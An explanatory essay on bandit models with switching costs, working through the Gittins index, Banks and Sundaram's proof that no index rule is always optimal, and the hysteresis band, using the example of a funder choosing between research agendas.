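# Bandit models with switching costs, and when to abandon a research agenda

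## What is a bandit problem, and what does the Gittins index solve?

In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among several options of uncertain value and learns about an option only by choosing it. The name comes from a slot machine (a "one-armed bandit") with several levers, each of which pays out at its own unknown rate. The problem began in statistics, when Thompson asked how to divide people between two treatments so that fewer of them would receive the worse one (Niño-Mora, *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*, 2023). Economists and operations researchers have since used the same model for job search, scheduling and research planning. Most of this work assumes that switching options costs nothing. A switching cost changes both the mathematics and the practical advice.

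Suppose a funder has enough money to support one research agenda a year, where an agenda is a line of research with its own people, tools and questions. In AI safety, one agenda might study what happens inside a trained model, while another might look for ways to supervise models on tasks that people cannot easily check. The funder does not know in advance which agenda will produce anything of value. Supporting an agenda for a year yields both that year's output and evidence about whether the agenda is worth supporting the next year. An agenda without support yields neither. The agenda expected to produce the most this year may not be the one the funder would learn the most from, so a good policy has to weigh immediate output against information.

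### The parts of the model

Each option is called an arm. Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, describe an arm by the states it can be in, the reward it gives in each state, and the probabilities with which it moves to a new state when someone plays it. In the classical version of the problem, an arm's state is the decision-maker's current belief about how rewarding the arm is. A good year raises the funder's opinion of an agenda and a bad year lowers it, by amounts that follow from the rules of probability. The reward is the value of the year's output.

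Later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of next year's reward relative to this year's, so a reward t years away has weight β^t. It can reflect impatience or the chance that the work will end. A funder who cares equally about every year, but sees a 10 per cent chance each year that the programme will close, should use β = 0.9. A steady reward of 1 per year is then worth 1 + β + β² + … = 1/(1−β) = 10. This sum is the effective horizon in years, which is 2 when β is 0.5 and 100 when β is 0.99. The funder aims to maximise the expected total of discounted rewards.

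Even without any uncertainty, the choice is less obvious than it looks. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, a set of Cambridge lecture slides, starts from two arms whose successive rewards are:

- arm A: 3, 10, 4, 9, 12, 1, …
- arm B: 5, 6, 2, 15, 2, 7, …

Each play takes the next number from one row, and the other row stays where it is. A greedy player, who always takes the larger of the two numbers available, collects 5, 6, 3, 10, 4, 9, 12, 2 and 15, which has a discounted value of about 41.8 at β = 0.9. Taking the first five numbers of arm A and then the first four of arm B collects the same nine rewards in a different order, worth about 43.2. The greedy player started on arm B because 5 is more than 3, which delayed the 10 and the 12 that come after the 3 in arm A. In a real bandit problem, the player cannot see the numbers ahead and must rely on probabilities.

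### Two definitions of one number

The Gittins index, named after the British mathematician John Gittins, is a score for a single arm in its current state. Its two common definitions give the same number.

The first way to define the Gittins index is to compare the arm with a sure payoff. Suppose the funder can either work on the uncertain agenda, with the freedom to stop at any time, or take a guaranteed reward of λ per year for ever. The funder should try the agenda if λ is very low and take the guarantee if it is very high. The index is the value of λ at which the two choices are equally good. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, regard this comparison of an uncertain option with an equivalent certain one as the central idea of the theory. Some authors, including Banks and Sundaram, offer a lump sum for stopping instead of a yearly payment. This changes only the scale, since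 λ per year for ever is worth a lump sum of λ/(1−β).

The second definition is a rate of return. A stopping rule is any instruction for when to quit that relies only on what has happened so far, such as "stop after two bad years in a row". For each stopping rule, divide the expected discounted reward up to the moment of stopping by the expected discounted time up to that moment:

(expected value of r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + … until stopping) ÷ (expected value of 1 + β + β² + … until stopping)

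The index is the highest ratio that any stopping rule can reach if it plays the arm at least once. According to *The Gittins index is optimal for dynamic allocation with conditionally independent filtrations* (2023), Gittins's original formulation took this form. In Weber's example the rewards are known, so a stopping rule is just a number of plays. If both rows end after the six numbers shown, arm A's ratio peaks at about 7.25 after five plays, and arm B's peaks at about 6.67 after four. Arm A therefore has the higher index, and the better of the two orders above began with it.

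A little algebra connects the definitions. The funder should try the agenda whenever some stopping rule makes pursuing it first and then receiving λ forever worth at least as much as receiving λ forever from the start. The λ payments after stopping are the same on both sides, so they cancel. The agenda's expected discounted reward before stopping must therefore be at least λ times the expected discounted time before stopping. The largest λ that satisfies this condition is the highest attainable ratio of that reward to that time.

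### The theorem and its conditions

Gittins and Jones proved in a 1974 paper that the best policy is always to play an arm with the highest current index. An index policy is any rule like this, which scores each arm from its own features alone and plays the one with the highest score.

The result is surprising because the problem looks too large for such a simple answer. Weber repeats Peter Whittle's story of an eminent colleague who, when asked what he would say if told the problem had been solved, replied that it was "not of such a nature that it can be solved". The standard method, dynamic programming, works out the value of every combination of the arms' states, and Niño-Mora points out that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of arms. For ten agendas, each with a hundred possible states, there are 10²⁰ combinations, but the index policy needs only a thousand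 scores, one for each state of each agenda.

One proof, which Weber sets out in his slides, imagines a gambler who pays the arms' owner a fee for every play. Each arm's fee starts at its index, which is the highest fee at which the gambler would agree to play the arm at least once, with the right to stop at any time afterwards. Whenever the gambler is about to stop playing an arm, the owner lowers its fee just enough to make play worthwhile again, so the fee never rises. Because the fees are fair, the gambler can't expect a profit from any way of switching between arms, and the expected reward from any policy is therefore at most the expected total of the fees paid. That total is largest when the gambler pays the high fees early, before discounting shrinks them. Always playing the arm with the highest index does this and also lets the gambler break even, so no other policy can earn more.

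The argument leans on several assumptions:

- The arms are independent, so that work on one agenda reveals nothing about another.
- An idle arm does not change. The funder can return after ten years and find the agenda exactly as it was.
- The decision-maker plays one arm at a time.
- Discounting is geometric, which means that the same factor β applies between any two consecutive periods.
- The horizon is infinite, with no fixed final date.
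- Switching between arms is free.

Scully and Terenin call their own statement of the Gittins index theorem "rather fragile", and add that small generalisations often break the proof beyond repair. Banks and Sundaram cite Berry and Fristedt as showing that the theorem needs geometric discounting. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) reports that every proof of the theorem relies on both geometric discounting and an infinite horizon. The theorem also does not hold in general when switching has a cost, and real research agendas fit most of the other conditions poorly.

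Gittins was interested in how to choose research projects from early on. His 1968 doctoral thesis dealt with allocating resources in chemical research, and in 1971 he published "An index for sequential project selection" in *R&D Management*. *Gittins-index heuristics for research planning* (1995) describes research planning as an important part of the motivation for his work, but also lists features of real research that his framework leaves out, such as tasks that influence one another.

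### An arm that one trial settles

The simplest arm with something to learn appears in Banks and Sundaram's proofs. Here, the arm is a research agenda that works with probability x. It yields a reward of 1 every year forever if it works, and 0 if it doesn't. One year of work reveals whether it works, and the expected reward in that year is x.

To find its index, set the agenda against a sure λ per year. Taking the sure payoff from the start is worth λ/(1−β). Trying the agenda first brings x in the first year. After that the funder either has an agenda that works, worth 1/(1−β), or gives up and takes the sure payoff, worth λ/(1−β). The two plans are equally good when

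λ/(1−β) = x + β[x/(1−β) + (1−x)λ/(1−β)].

Multiplying both sides by 1−β and collecting terms gives λ = x + β(1−x)λ, and therefore

**index = x / (1 − β(1−x)).**

For x = 0.5 and β = 0.9, this is 0.5/0.55, or about 0.909. Under the second definition, the best stopping rule is to quit after one year if the agenda fails and never to quit if it works. The expected discounted reward is then 5 and the expected discounted time is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, which gives the same index, 5/5.5.

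So an agenda with an expected payoff of 0.5 a year is as attractive as a guaranteed 0.909 a year, because the funder can drop it after one year if it fails and keep it for good if it works. A funder who had to commit to it forever, whatever the first year showed, would value it at 0.5. Suppose a sure payoff of 0.8 is available elsewhere. Trying the agenda then gives up 0.3 of expected reward in the first year for an even chance of an extra 0.2 in every later year. Those later gains are worth 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 if the agenda works, or 0.9 on average, so the trial has an expected net gain of 0.6.

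How large the gap is depends on how long the funder can expect to enjoy a success. The formula gives these values of the index:

| Chance that the agenda works (x) | β = 0.5 (horizon 2) | β = 0.9 (horizon 10) | β = 0.99 (horizon 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

At β = 0.9, an agenda with a one-in-ten chance of working should be tried before one that pays a guaranteed 0.5. If β is low enough that the effective horizon is two years, the same agenda is worth less than one that pays a guaranteed 0.2.

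The value of a research agenda rarely becomes clear in a single year, but the same effect appears when learning is gradual. Weber gives a table of indices for drugs that either succeed or fail with each patient, again with β = 0.9. The index is 0.5163 for a drug with two successes and three failures, and 0.5156 for a drug with six successes and seven failures. The policy tries the first drug next, even though its success rate so far is 40 per cent against 46, because five patients provide less evidence than thirteen, so its true success rate could more easily be much higher than its record.

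The index also favours options with a large best case. Scully and Terenin illustrate this with the Pandora's box problem, in which a player pays to open boxes and keeps one prize. The player already holds a prize of 10, and opening either of two more boxes costs 1. One contains 14 with probability one half, the other contains 18 with probability one fifth, and each is otherwise empty. The first box has nearly twice the expected prize (7 against 3.6), but the second has the higher index (13 against 12), and opening it first gives a slightly better expected result (11.4 against 11.3). The player loses only the opening fee on an empty box, so the size of the possible prize matters more than the average.

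### What a switching cost is

In all these examples, the funder loses nothing by moving from one arm to another. A switching cost is whatever the decision-maker loses by making that move. Banks and Sundaram divide it into a cost of leaving the old arm and a cost of entering the new one. In research, leaving an agenda may mean paying out contracts, dropping half-finished experiments and losing a team whose skills do not carry over. Entering one may mean recruiting, building new tools and waiting while newcomers to the subject produce little.

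Some of these losses are in money, and others are in output or time. To compare them with an arm's rewards, it helps to express them all as a single number c, measured in units of one period's reward. If a working agenda yields a reward of 1 per year, then c = 2 means that changing direction loses as much as two years of successful work would yield. Money already spent on the old agenda is not part of c, because it is gone whether the funder stays or leaves.

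## Why is no index rule optimal once switching has a cost?

With a switching cost, following the Gittins index can lose more than it gains. Suppose that β = 0.9 and a funder supports an agenda with a sure payoff of 0.50 a year while another offers a sure 0.55. The Gittins index of a sure payoff is the payoff itself, so a funder who follows the index rule switches to the second agenda. The extra 0.05 a year is worth 0.5 over an effective horizon of ten years. If switching costs c = 1, the funder ends up 0.5 worse off than by staying.

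Banks and Sundaram proved that even a score that includes the switching cost cannot be optimal in every problem. They assume that a score that is always optimal exists, work out the values it must take in some very simple problems, and then find a problem in which those values lead to the wrong choice.

### A score must reflect which arm is in use

In the most general case, each pair of arms has its own switching cost, so the cost of moving from agenda 1 might be low if the move is to agenda 2 and high if it is to agenda 3. Banks and Sundaram exclude this case because a score computed from one arm's features cannot reflect a cost that depends on two arms. They assume instead that the cost of entering an arm does not depend on where the decision-maker comes from, and that the cost of leaving it does not depend on where the decision-maker goes next.

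Even with these simpler costs, a score fails if it ignores which arm is in use. Suppose a funder can choose between two agendas, each of which can be settled by one trial. Agenda 1 has already failed and will never yield anything. Agenda 2 has a 10 per cent chance of working, which at β = 0.9 gives it an expected total value of 0.1 × 10 = 1. A funder who has started neither should choose agenda 2, so agenda 2 must have the higher score. But if the funder is already on agenda 1 and leaving it costs 2, moving would cost more than the expected gain of 1, so the best policy is to stay on agenda 1 for ever. The rule still picks agenda 2, because the scores don't depend on which agenda the funder is on.

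Banks and Sundaram therefore let the index take two values for each state of an arm, one for when the arm is in use and one for when it is idle. The index may otherwise be any function of the arm's state, rewards, transition probabilities and costs, as long as it does not depend on the other arms.

The Gittins theorem does not cover switching costs because it assumes that an idle arm does not change. Li and Liu (2021), in *Multi-token Markov Game with Switching Costs*, point out that when a player leaves an arm, it in effect becomes a "dummy copy" of itself, which can be played again only after paying a fee. The theorem therefore no longer guarantees that an index rule is optimal, but this does not show that every index rule must fail, so a separate proof was needed.

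### Exit costs as a deposit

The proof is shorter if all the costs fall on entry. Suppose an agenda costs c to enter and d to leave. Banks and Sundaram replace it with an agenda that costs c + d to enter and nothing to leave, and that pays an extra (1−β)d in every year of work. The funder in effect pays a deposit of d at the start and earns interest on it while the work continues.

If the funder stays for t years, the interest is worth (1−β)d(1 + β + … + β^(t−1)) = d(1 − β^t), so the net cost is c + d − d(1 − β^t) = c + β^t d. The original agenda costs the same when valued at the time of entry, since the funder pays c at once and d after t years. With c = d = 1, β = 0.9 and a stay of three years, both versions cost 1.729.

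The funder never paid a deposit on the agenda in use at the start, so the rewriting raises the value of every policy by the same amount and does not change the ranking of policies. From here on, c is only a cost of entry.

### The cost of coming back

The proof depends on whether a funder who leaves the incumbent for a challenger would ever return. Suppose the challenger may disappoint. If the funder would come back after a disappointment, leaving risks paying twice, once to enter the challenger and once to re-enter the incumbent, so a high cost of return is a reason to stay. But if even the challenger's worst outcome would beat the incumbent, the funder will never come back, and the cost of returning is irrelevant.

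The incumbent's score should therefore include the cost of return when the funder compares it with some challengers but not others. An index cannot do this, because it must score the incumbent independently of the challenger.

### Measuring an agenda against sure payoffs

To prove this, Banks and Sundaram start with arms whose rewards are certain. Suppose the current agenda yields a₁ per year and an idle one would yield a₂. Staying is worth a₁/(1−β) and moving is worth a₂/(1−β) − c, so the funder should stay whenever a₁ is at least a₂ − c(1−β). The term c(1−β) is the switching cost spread over all future years as a constant charge. With β = 0.9 and c = 1, it is 0.1 a year.

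Any optimal index must rank sure payoffs in this way. Only the order of the scores matters, so any scale that preserves it will work. A convenient one gives an arm with a sure payoff of *a* a score of *a* when it is in use and *a* − *c*(1−β) when it is idle. Comparing every other arm with sure payoffs then determines its score.

The other arm in the proof is the one-trial agenda from the previous section, which works with probability x. Let the funder start on a sure payoff of a. Staying there for good is worth a/(1−β). The alternative is to pay c and try the agenda for a year, then keep it if it works, or pay c again and return to the sure payoff if it fails. The two plans are equally good when

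a/(1−β) = −c + x + β[x/(1−β) + (1−x)(a/(1−β) − c)].

Multiplying both sides by 1−β and collecting the terms in a gives

**a = [x − c(1−β)(1 + β(1−x))] / (1 − β(1−x)).**

This value is the agenda's score when it is idle. If c is zero, it reduces to the Gittins index. The cost appears twice, once in full for entering the agenda and once with weight β(1−x) for coming back after a failure. The formula assumes that a funder would pay to return after a failed trial, which requires a/(1−β) ≥ c. Substituting the formula for a turns this condition into x ≥ 2c(1−β).

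Now let the funder start on the agenda, before its trial year, with the sure payoff idle. Leaving at once is worth a/(1−β) − c; call this amount S. Running the trial first is worth x/(1−β) + β(1−x)S, because the funder leaves for the sure payoff only if the trial fails. Setting the two equal gives S = x/[(1−β)(1 − β(1−x))], and therefore

**a = x/(1 − β(1−x)) + c(1−β).**

An idle sure payoff of a has the score a − c(1−β), so the score of the agenda in use is x/(1 − β(1−x)). This is its ordinary Gittins index, which does not depend on c. A funder who leaves for a sure payoff learns nothing afterwards and so has no reason to return.

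For x = 0.5, β = 0.9 and c = 1, the formulas give thresholds of 0.645 and 1.009. A funder who holds a sure payoff should give it up for the agenda only if the payoff is below 0.645. A funder already on the agenda should leave it only for a sure payoff above 1.009, slightly more than the agenda would yield even if it worked. If switching were free, both thresholds would be 0.909.

If entry costs differ between arms, the first of these comparisons is enough to show that no index rule is optimal. The cost of returning to the sure payoff is the entry cost of that rival arm. Suppose x = 0.5 and β = 0.9 still hold, and the agenda costs 2.5 to enter. If the funder can return to the sure payoff for free, the agenda is worth trying when that payoff is below about 0.45. If returning also costs 2.5, the threshold drops to 0.25. The agenda is the same in both cases, so no score based on the agenda alone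 can be right in both. The rest of the proof covers the case where every arm has the same entry cost, because a referee suggested that an optimal index might still exist there.

### The counterexample

Banks and Sundaram set β = 1/2 and c = 1/2, so the yearly charge c(1−β) is 1/4. The incumbent is a one-trial agenda with x = 3/17, or about 0.18, and the challenger is another one with y = 27/50, or 0.54. The comparisons with sure payoffs leave only one possible score for each:

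- incumbent, in use: (3/17) / (1 − ½ × 14/17) = 3/10 = 0.300
- challenger, idle: (0.54 − ¼ × 1.23) / 0.77 = 93/308, or about 0.302

The challenger has the higher score, so the index rule switches at once. We can check whether that is right by calculating the value of each plan directly.

If the funder switches first, the challenger has an expected total value of 0.54 × 2 = 1.08, or 0.580 after the switching cost of 0.5. If the challenger fails, the funder does not go back, because re-entering the incumbent would cost 0.5 and its expected total value is only 2 × 3/17 = 0.353. If the funder instead stays for the trial year first, the incumbent contributes the same 0.353. It fails with probability 14/17, and the funder then moves to the challenger, whose net value of 0.580 is halved because the move comes a year later. The total is 0.353 + ½ × 14/17 × 0.580, or about 0.592. Staying first is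 therefore better, and the index rule, which switches first, loses about 2 per cent of the attainable value.

The challenger's score of 0.302 came from comparing it with a sure payoff, to which the funder could return if the challenger failed. Returning to a sure 0.302 a year costs 0.5 and brings in 0.604, so the option to return raises the challenger's score. The funder would not gain by returning to the actual incumbent, because much of its score of 0.300 reflects the freedom to leave it for something better if it fails, and nothing better remains once the challenger has failed. Without a worthwhile return, the challenger's score should be y − c(1−β) = 0.290, which is below 0.300. The challenger would therefore need one score against a sure payoff and another against this incumbent.

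The same conflict appears in four pairwise choices with β = c = 1/2. In the table, staying on a sure payoff means staying permanently, and staying on a one-trial agenda means running its trial year and leaving if it fails.

| In use | Idle | Value of staying | Value of switching | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sure 0.301 | challenger (y = 27/50) | 0.6020 | 0.6035 | switch |
| sure 0.301 | sure 0.5505 | 0.6020 | 0.6010 | stay |
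| incumbent (x = 3/17) | sure 0.5505 | 0.6004 | 0.6010 | switch |
| incumbent (x = 3/17) | challenger (y = 27/50) | 0.5918 | 0.5800 | stay |

To get the three choices involving sure payoffs right, an index must score the idle challenger above the sure payoff of 0.301 in use, that payoff above the idle sure payoff of 0.5505, and the idle sure payoff above the incumbent. The challenger then scores above the incumbent, but the best choice between those two is to stay with the incumbent, so no index can get all four choices right.

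The 2 per cent loss depends on the numbers in the example, and it can be larger. Suppose β = 0.9 and c = 1, the incumbent has a 5 per cent chance of working, and the challenger has a 30 per cent chance. The formulas give scores of 0.345 for the incumbent in use and 0.370 for the idle challenger, so the index rule switches. Switching first is worth 2.00, while staying for the trial year first is worth 2.21, so the rule loses nearly 10 per cent. Staying is better because, although the incumbent is unlikely to work, the funder has already paid to enter it and needs only one more year to find out whether it does.

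The impossibility also holds without discounting or an infinite horizon. Li and Liu study a finite game in which a player advances several random processes, one step at a time, until one of them reaches a target. Each step has a cost, and so does each switch between processes. The player wants to minimize the expected total cost, so an index rule picks the process with the lowest score. In their counterexample, an optimal index would have to give the process in use a score of 1/20 and the idle one 1/25, which favours switching. But switching first has an expected cost of 0.348, compared with 0.346 for staying first.

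### Problems that keep an optimal index

In some problems, starting something new has a cost and an index rule is still optimal. The best known is the Pandora's box problem from the previous section, which Weitzman posed and solved in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979).

Weitzman's main example is about research. An organisation wants a cheaper way to make a product and could develop either of two technologies, but would use at most one. The interest rate is 10 per cent per period.

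| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of development | 15 | 20 |
| Time needed | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 |
| Expected value if developed alone | 55.5 | 19.7 |

Weitzman shows that the organisation should develop omega first, even though alpha is cheaper, quicker, less risky and worth more on average. Starting with omega has an expected value of 56.3, against 55.9 for starting with alpha. His index, which he calls the reservation price, is the sure reward that would make the searcher indifferent between taking it and opening the box first. It is about 58.0 for omega and 55.8 for alpha. The optimal rule is to open the box with the highest reservation price and to stop once the best prize found exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

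The searcher in this problem pays each box's fee only once and, as Banks and Sundaram note, later visits are free even after a visit to another box. The fee is therefore a negative reward on the first play of an arm. Olszewski and Weber (2015), in *A more general Pandora's rule?*, use this fact to derive Weitzman's rule from the Gittins theorem. In their version, the first play of an arm costs the fee and reveals the prize, and a later play collects the prize and ends the game.

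The same change to the fee also makes the index rule optimal in Banks and Sundaram's counterexample. Suppose the funder pays 0.5 to enter the challenger for the first time and nothing to return to either agenda afterwards. The challenger's score becomes (0.54 − 0.25)/0.77, or about 0.377, while the incumbent's remains 0.300, so the index rule switches. Switching first is now worth more than staying first, 0.661 against an unchanged 0.592, because the funder can return to the untested incumbent for free if the challenger fails. An index rule can therefore be optimal when the only charge is for starting an agenda, but it may not be when returning also costs money. Weitzman's model does not fit an agenda whose team disperses when the funding ends, because returning to that agenda means paying to rebuild the team.

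Weitzman warned that his rule "does not readily generalize", and listed several features of real research that could make it fail. One is a limit on how many projects the organisation can develop. If it could develop only one of its two technologies, it should choose alpha, even though alpha has the lower reservation price. Another is a project that pays out before the search ends, since it might then be best to start with a cheap and safe project to collect its interim rewards. He also listed projects whose results reveal something about one another, and projects that the organisation can abandon halfway.

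Later work has made these limits more exact. Olszewski and Weber let the searcher benefit from all the prizes found, as a student benefits from every course taken while choosing a main subject. Under mild conditions on how prizes combine, they prove that a generalised version of Weitzman's rule is optimal for all fees and prize distributions only if the best prize counts differently from the rest and each other prize adds a separate amount to the total benefit. In *Pandoras box*, the searcher may take a box without looking inside, and that change alone makes index policies suboptimal.

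An index rule can also be optimal when every switch has a cost, if the arms are simple enough. Van Oyen, Pandelis and Teneketzis (1992) found optimal index rules for some scheduling problems in which a server handles several queues of jobs and incurs a penalty for moving between them. In *Stationary Multi Choice Bandit Problems*, Bergemann and Välimäki show that the Gittins index still characterises the best choice when switching costs are added to what they call stationary bandit problems.

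### What the theorem rules out

Banks and Sundaram proved that every index strategy is suboptimal in at least one bandit problem with switching costs, even if every arm has the same entry cost. Later papers often shorten this to the statement that no index strategy is optimal when switching is costly, but an index may still be optimal in a particular problem. For instance, the scores used in the proof always lead to the right choice between sure payoffs. The theorem does not quantify how much an index loses when it is suboptimal.

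An optimal policy still exists, even though no index is optimal in every problem. Banks and Sundaram point out that the standard methods of dynamic programming still apply, and that some optimal policy depends only on the current state of every arm and which arm is in use. But finding that policy takes a lot of calculation, because it must specify a choice for every combination of the arms' states and the arm in use. An index that was optimal in every problem would have needed only two scores for each state of each arm, one for when the arm is in use and one for when it isn't.

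The theorem does not exclude an index rule that is nearly optimal, or optimal in most cases, and such a rule would be almost as useful to a funder. Li and Liu prove that a simple index keeps the expected cost in their game within a fixed multiple of the lowest possible when switching costs are equal. For the discounted problem, Asawa and Teneketzis (1996) proposed separate scores for continuing an arm and for switching to it. According to *A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits*, these scores partially characterise the optimal policies.

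## What should replace the index, and how sticky is the result?

Most later work on switching costs builds on a pair of scores that Asawa and Teneketzis proposed in 1996. The continuation index applies to the arm in use and is simply its Gittins index. The switching index applies to an idle arm, and differs only in subtracting the start-up cost c from the reward:

**continuation index = highest value of (expected discounted reward until stopping) ÷ (expected discounted time until stopping)**

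**switching index = highest value of (expected discounted reward until stopping − c) ÷ (expected discounted time until stopping)**

As before, the highest value is taken over all stopping rules that play the arm at least once. A funder who uses both indices switches only if a challenger's switching index is higher than the incumbent's continuation index.

For a sure payoff of a, the two indices are a and a − c(1−β), the same scores that Banks and Sundaram used. The one-trial agenda with x = 0.5 and β = 0.9 has a continuation index of 5/5.5, or 0.909, its Gittins index from the first section. A start-up cost of c = 1 leaves the best stopping rule unchanged and lowers the reward from 5 to 4, so the switching index is 4/5.5, or 0.727. In general it is

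**switching index = (x − c(1−β)) / (1 − β(1−x)),**

provided that x is at least c(1−β).

A start-up cost can change which idle agenda is the most attractive. If this one-trial agenda and a sure payoff of 0.85 are both idle and both cost c to enter, the agenda has the higher switching index at c = 0.5 (0.818 against 0.80), but the sure payoff has the higher index at c = 1 (0.75 against 0.727). The funder may have to leave the agenda after a year, so a high entry cost lowers its index more than that of an option the funder would keep for good.

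A switching cost can also lengthen the run an arm should get once it has started. Weber's arm B yields rewards of 5, 6, 2, 15, 2 and 7, and its ratio of reward to time peaks after four plays if starting is free. With a start-up cost of 10, the ratio is 3.77 after four plays and 3.93 after six, so the funder should continue through the poor fifth year to spread the cost over more output. *Optimizing sequential decision-making under risk* (Malekipirbazari, 2025) proves that the stopping time for the switching index is never earlier than the one for the continuation index.

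### What Asawa and Teneketzis proved

Their theorem describes only part of the optimal policy. As Malekipirbazari reports it, a funder following an optimal policy needs to make decisions only at the stopping times that achieve the appropriate index, and can carry on between them. It follows that staying is optimal if the incumbent's continuation index is at least as high as every challenger's switching index.

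To see why, suppose the funder plans to work on a challenger for a while and then return to the incumbent. Working on the incumbent first would bring the higher rate of return forward and save the cost of switching back. If the funder does not plan to return, another spell on the incumbent only delays the challenger. During the delay, the incumbent earns at least as much per year as the challenger could earn net of its start-up cost.

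The theorem leaves open what to do when a challenger has the higher score. Switching may be a mistake, as in Banks and Sundaram's counterexample, where the funder should try the incumbent first. The challenger's switching index there is 0.377 and the incumbent's continuation index is 0.300, so a funder who follows these indices switches at once and loses about 2 per cent of the attainable value.

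The error arises because the switching index includes the cost of entering the challenger but not the cost of returning to the incumbent. The loss can be larger, as in the previous section's example, where the incumbent has a 5 per cent chance of working and scores 0.345, and the challenger has a 30 per cent chance and scores 0.541. The scores favour switching by a wide margin, but a funder who follows them loses nearly 10 per cent.

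If the comparison favours staying, the funder can therefore stay without further calculation, as long as the model's assumptions hold. If it favours switching, the funder should first work out the value of trying the incumbent a little longer.

### The hysteresis band

An agenda's switching index and continuation index are the ends of a range called the hysteresis band. Suppose the alternative to the agenda is a sure payoff that the funder can take at any time for free. If the payoff is below the switching index, the funder should work on the agenda, even if that means paying to start it. If the payoff is above the continuation index, the funder should take it, even if the agenda is already running. If the payoff is between the two, the funder should keep doing whatever it is already doing. For the agenda with x = 0.5, β = 0.9 and c = 1, the band runs from 0.727 to 0.909.

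The band is wider if switching to the sure payoff also has a cost, which is more realistic when the alternative is another agenda. The indifference formulas from the previous section then give edges of 0.645 and 1.009. A funder who already has a sure payoff of 0.8 should keep it, while a funder already on the agenda should decline the same 0.8 and run the trial. If switching were free, both should choose the agenda, because 0.8 is below 0.909.

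| | Start the agenda if the sure payoff is below | Leave the agenda if the sure payoff is above |
|---|---|---|
| Free switching | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| Only the agenda costs 1 to enter | 0.727 | 0.909 |
| Both cost 1 to enter | 0.645 | 1.009 |
| Both cost 1, funder follows the pair of indices | 0.727 | 1.009 |

When both have a switching cost, the lower edge moves by 0.264 and the upper edge by 0.1. A funder who leaves the agenda for a sure payoff pays the cost once and never switches again, so it amounts to only 0.1 a year.

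A funder who leaves the sure payoff for the agenda has fewer years to recover the cost, because the agenda may fail after one year. The expected discounted time on the agenda is 5.5 years, so the entry cost of 1 comes to 1/5.5, or 0.182, a year. If the agenda fails, the funder also pays to switch back. That happens with probability 0.5 and a year later, so the expected discounted cost is 0.45, which adds 0.45/5.5, or 0.082, a year.

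These terms add up to a simple formula. Subtracting the lower edge from the upper one gives a width of

**2c / (expected discounted time on the agenda),**

where the expected discounted time is (1 − β(1−x))/(1−β). The band is therefore as wide as the cost of a round trip, spread over the time that the funder can expect to spend on the agenda. Like the formula for the lower edge, this assumes that the funder would pay to go back after a failure. With c = 1 and 5.5 years, the width is 0.364.

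The band is therefore widest for long shots. With β = 0.9 and c = 1, an agenda with a 20 per cent chance of working has an expected discounted time of 2.8 years. Its band runs from 0.10 to 0.81, so a funder with a sure payoff of 0.2 should not start it, but a funder already on it should not leave it for a sure 0.8 before seeing the result of the trial. A longer horizon makes the band much narrower. For x = 0.5 and c = 1, raising β to 0.99 makes the effective horizon 100 years, and the band then runs from 0.960 to 1.000.

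The last row of the table shows that the pair of indices gets the upper edge right but sets the lower edge too high, because it omits the cost of going back. With a sure payoff of 0.70, for instance, staying is worth 7.0 and trying the agenda is worth 6.7. A funder who follows the indices tries the agenda and loses about 4 per cent.

The same comparison gives the right answer if the funder starts with neither option in use. The funder then has to pay for whichever option comes first, and should choose the agenda if the sure payoff is below 0.827, the value at which the two switching indices are equal. Malekipirbazari proves more generally that the pair is optimal for one uncertain arm and one sure one. He appears to assume that neither arm is in use at the start, since his formula for the total cost includes a charge for entering the first arm. The pair can be wrong for a funder who already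 holds the sure payoff.

### An idle arm that becomes costly to restart

Another formulation builds the switching cost into the arms themselves. Each arm's state records what the funder believes about the agenda and whether the agenda was in use last year. Working on an agenda yields its normal reward, minus c if the agenda was idle last year. If the funder stops working on an agenda, its state changes from "in use" to "idle" until the funder restarts it.

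In this version, moving between arms is free, but an arm can change while nobody is working on it. Such arms are called restless bandits. Whittle introduced the general model in 1988 and proposed an index for it. Suppose the funder must pay a fixed charge for each year of work on an arm. The Whittle index is the charge at which working on the arm and resting it are equally good. Some restless arms have no such index, because raising the charge can make work worthwhile in a state where it wasn't before.

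Niño-Mora (2007), in *Two-Stage Index Computation for Bandits with Switching Penalties I*, proved that an arm with switching costs has a Whittle index if its combined cost of entry and exit is never negative. He also showed that this index is the same as Asawa and Teneketzis's pair. One step of the proof explains why hysteresis appears. The value of resting an agenda is the same whether or not it was in use last year, but working on it is worth c less if it was idle. So if resting is better for an agenda in use, it must also be better for the same agenda when idle. In some states, though, the funder should continue an agenda but not start it, and Niño-Mora calls this set of states the hysteresis region.

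The restated problem is still hard to solve exactly. According to Niño-Mora's review of restless bandits, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding an optimal policy for restless bandits is PSPACE-hard, even if every arm changes in a completely predictable way. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, and nobody knows a fast method for any PSPACE-hard problem. The proof covers restless bandits in general, and the special case of arms with switching costs could in principle be easier. However, *A Faster Index Algorithm*, the published version of Niño-Mora's 2007 paper, describes that case as intractable too.

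The pair of indices is much easier to calculate than an optimal policy. Asawa and Teneketzis suggested calculating both indices together by treating an arm with n states as one with 2n. This takes about eight times as much arithmetic as calculating the continuation index alone. Niño-Mora's method calculates the continuation index first, then uses the results to calculate the switching index with little extra work. In his tests on arms with 500 to 5,000 states, it was about four times as fast as the original method.

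### How much the pair of indices loses

Niño-Mora also measured how far the pair falls short of the optimal policy. His main experiment used 100 random problems, each with two projects of ten states. He drew each state's reward at random between 0 and 1, and set the transition probabilities by filling a table with random numbers and scaling each row to add up to one. He varied the start-up cost from 0 to 1 and the discount factor from 0.2 to 0.9, both in steps of 0.1.

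For each combination, he calculated the value of three policies: the optimal one, the pair of indices, and the plain Gittins index, which ignores the switching cost. A computer can exactly solve a problem with two projects of ten states each, so he could compare the pair of indices with the optimum. In further experiments, he gave the projects different costs, let the cost depend on a project's state, or added a third project.

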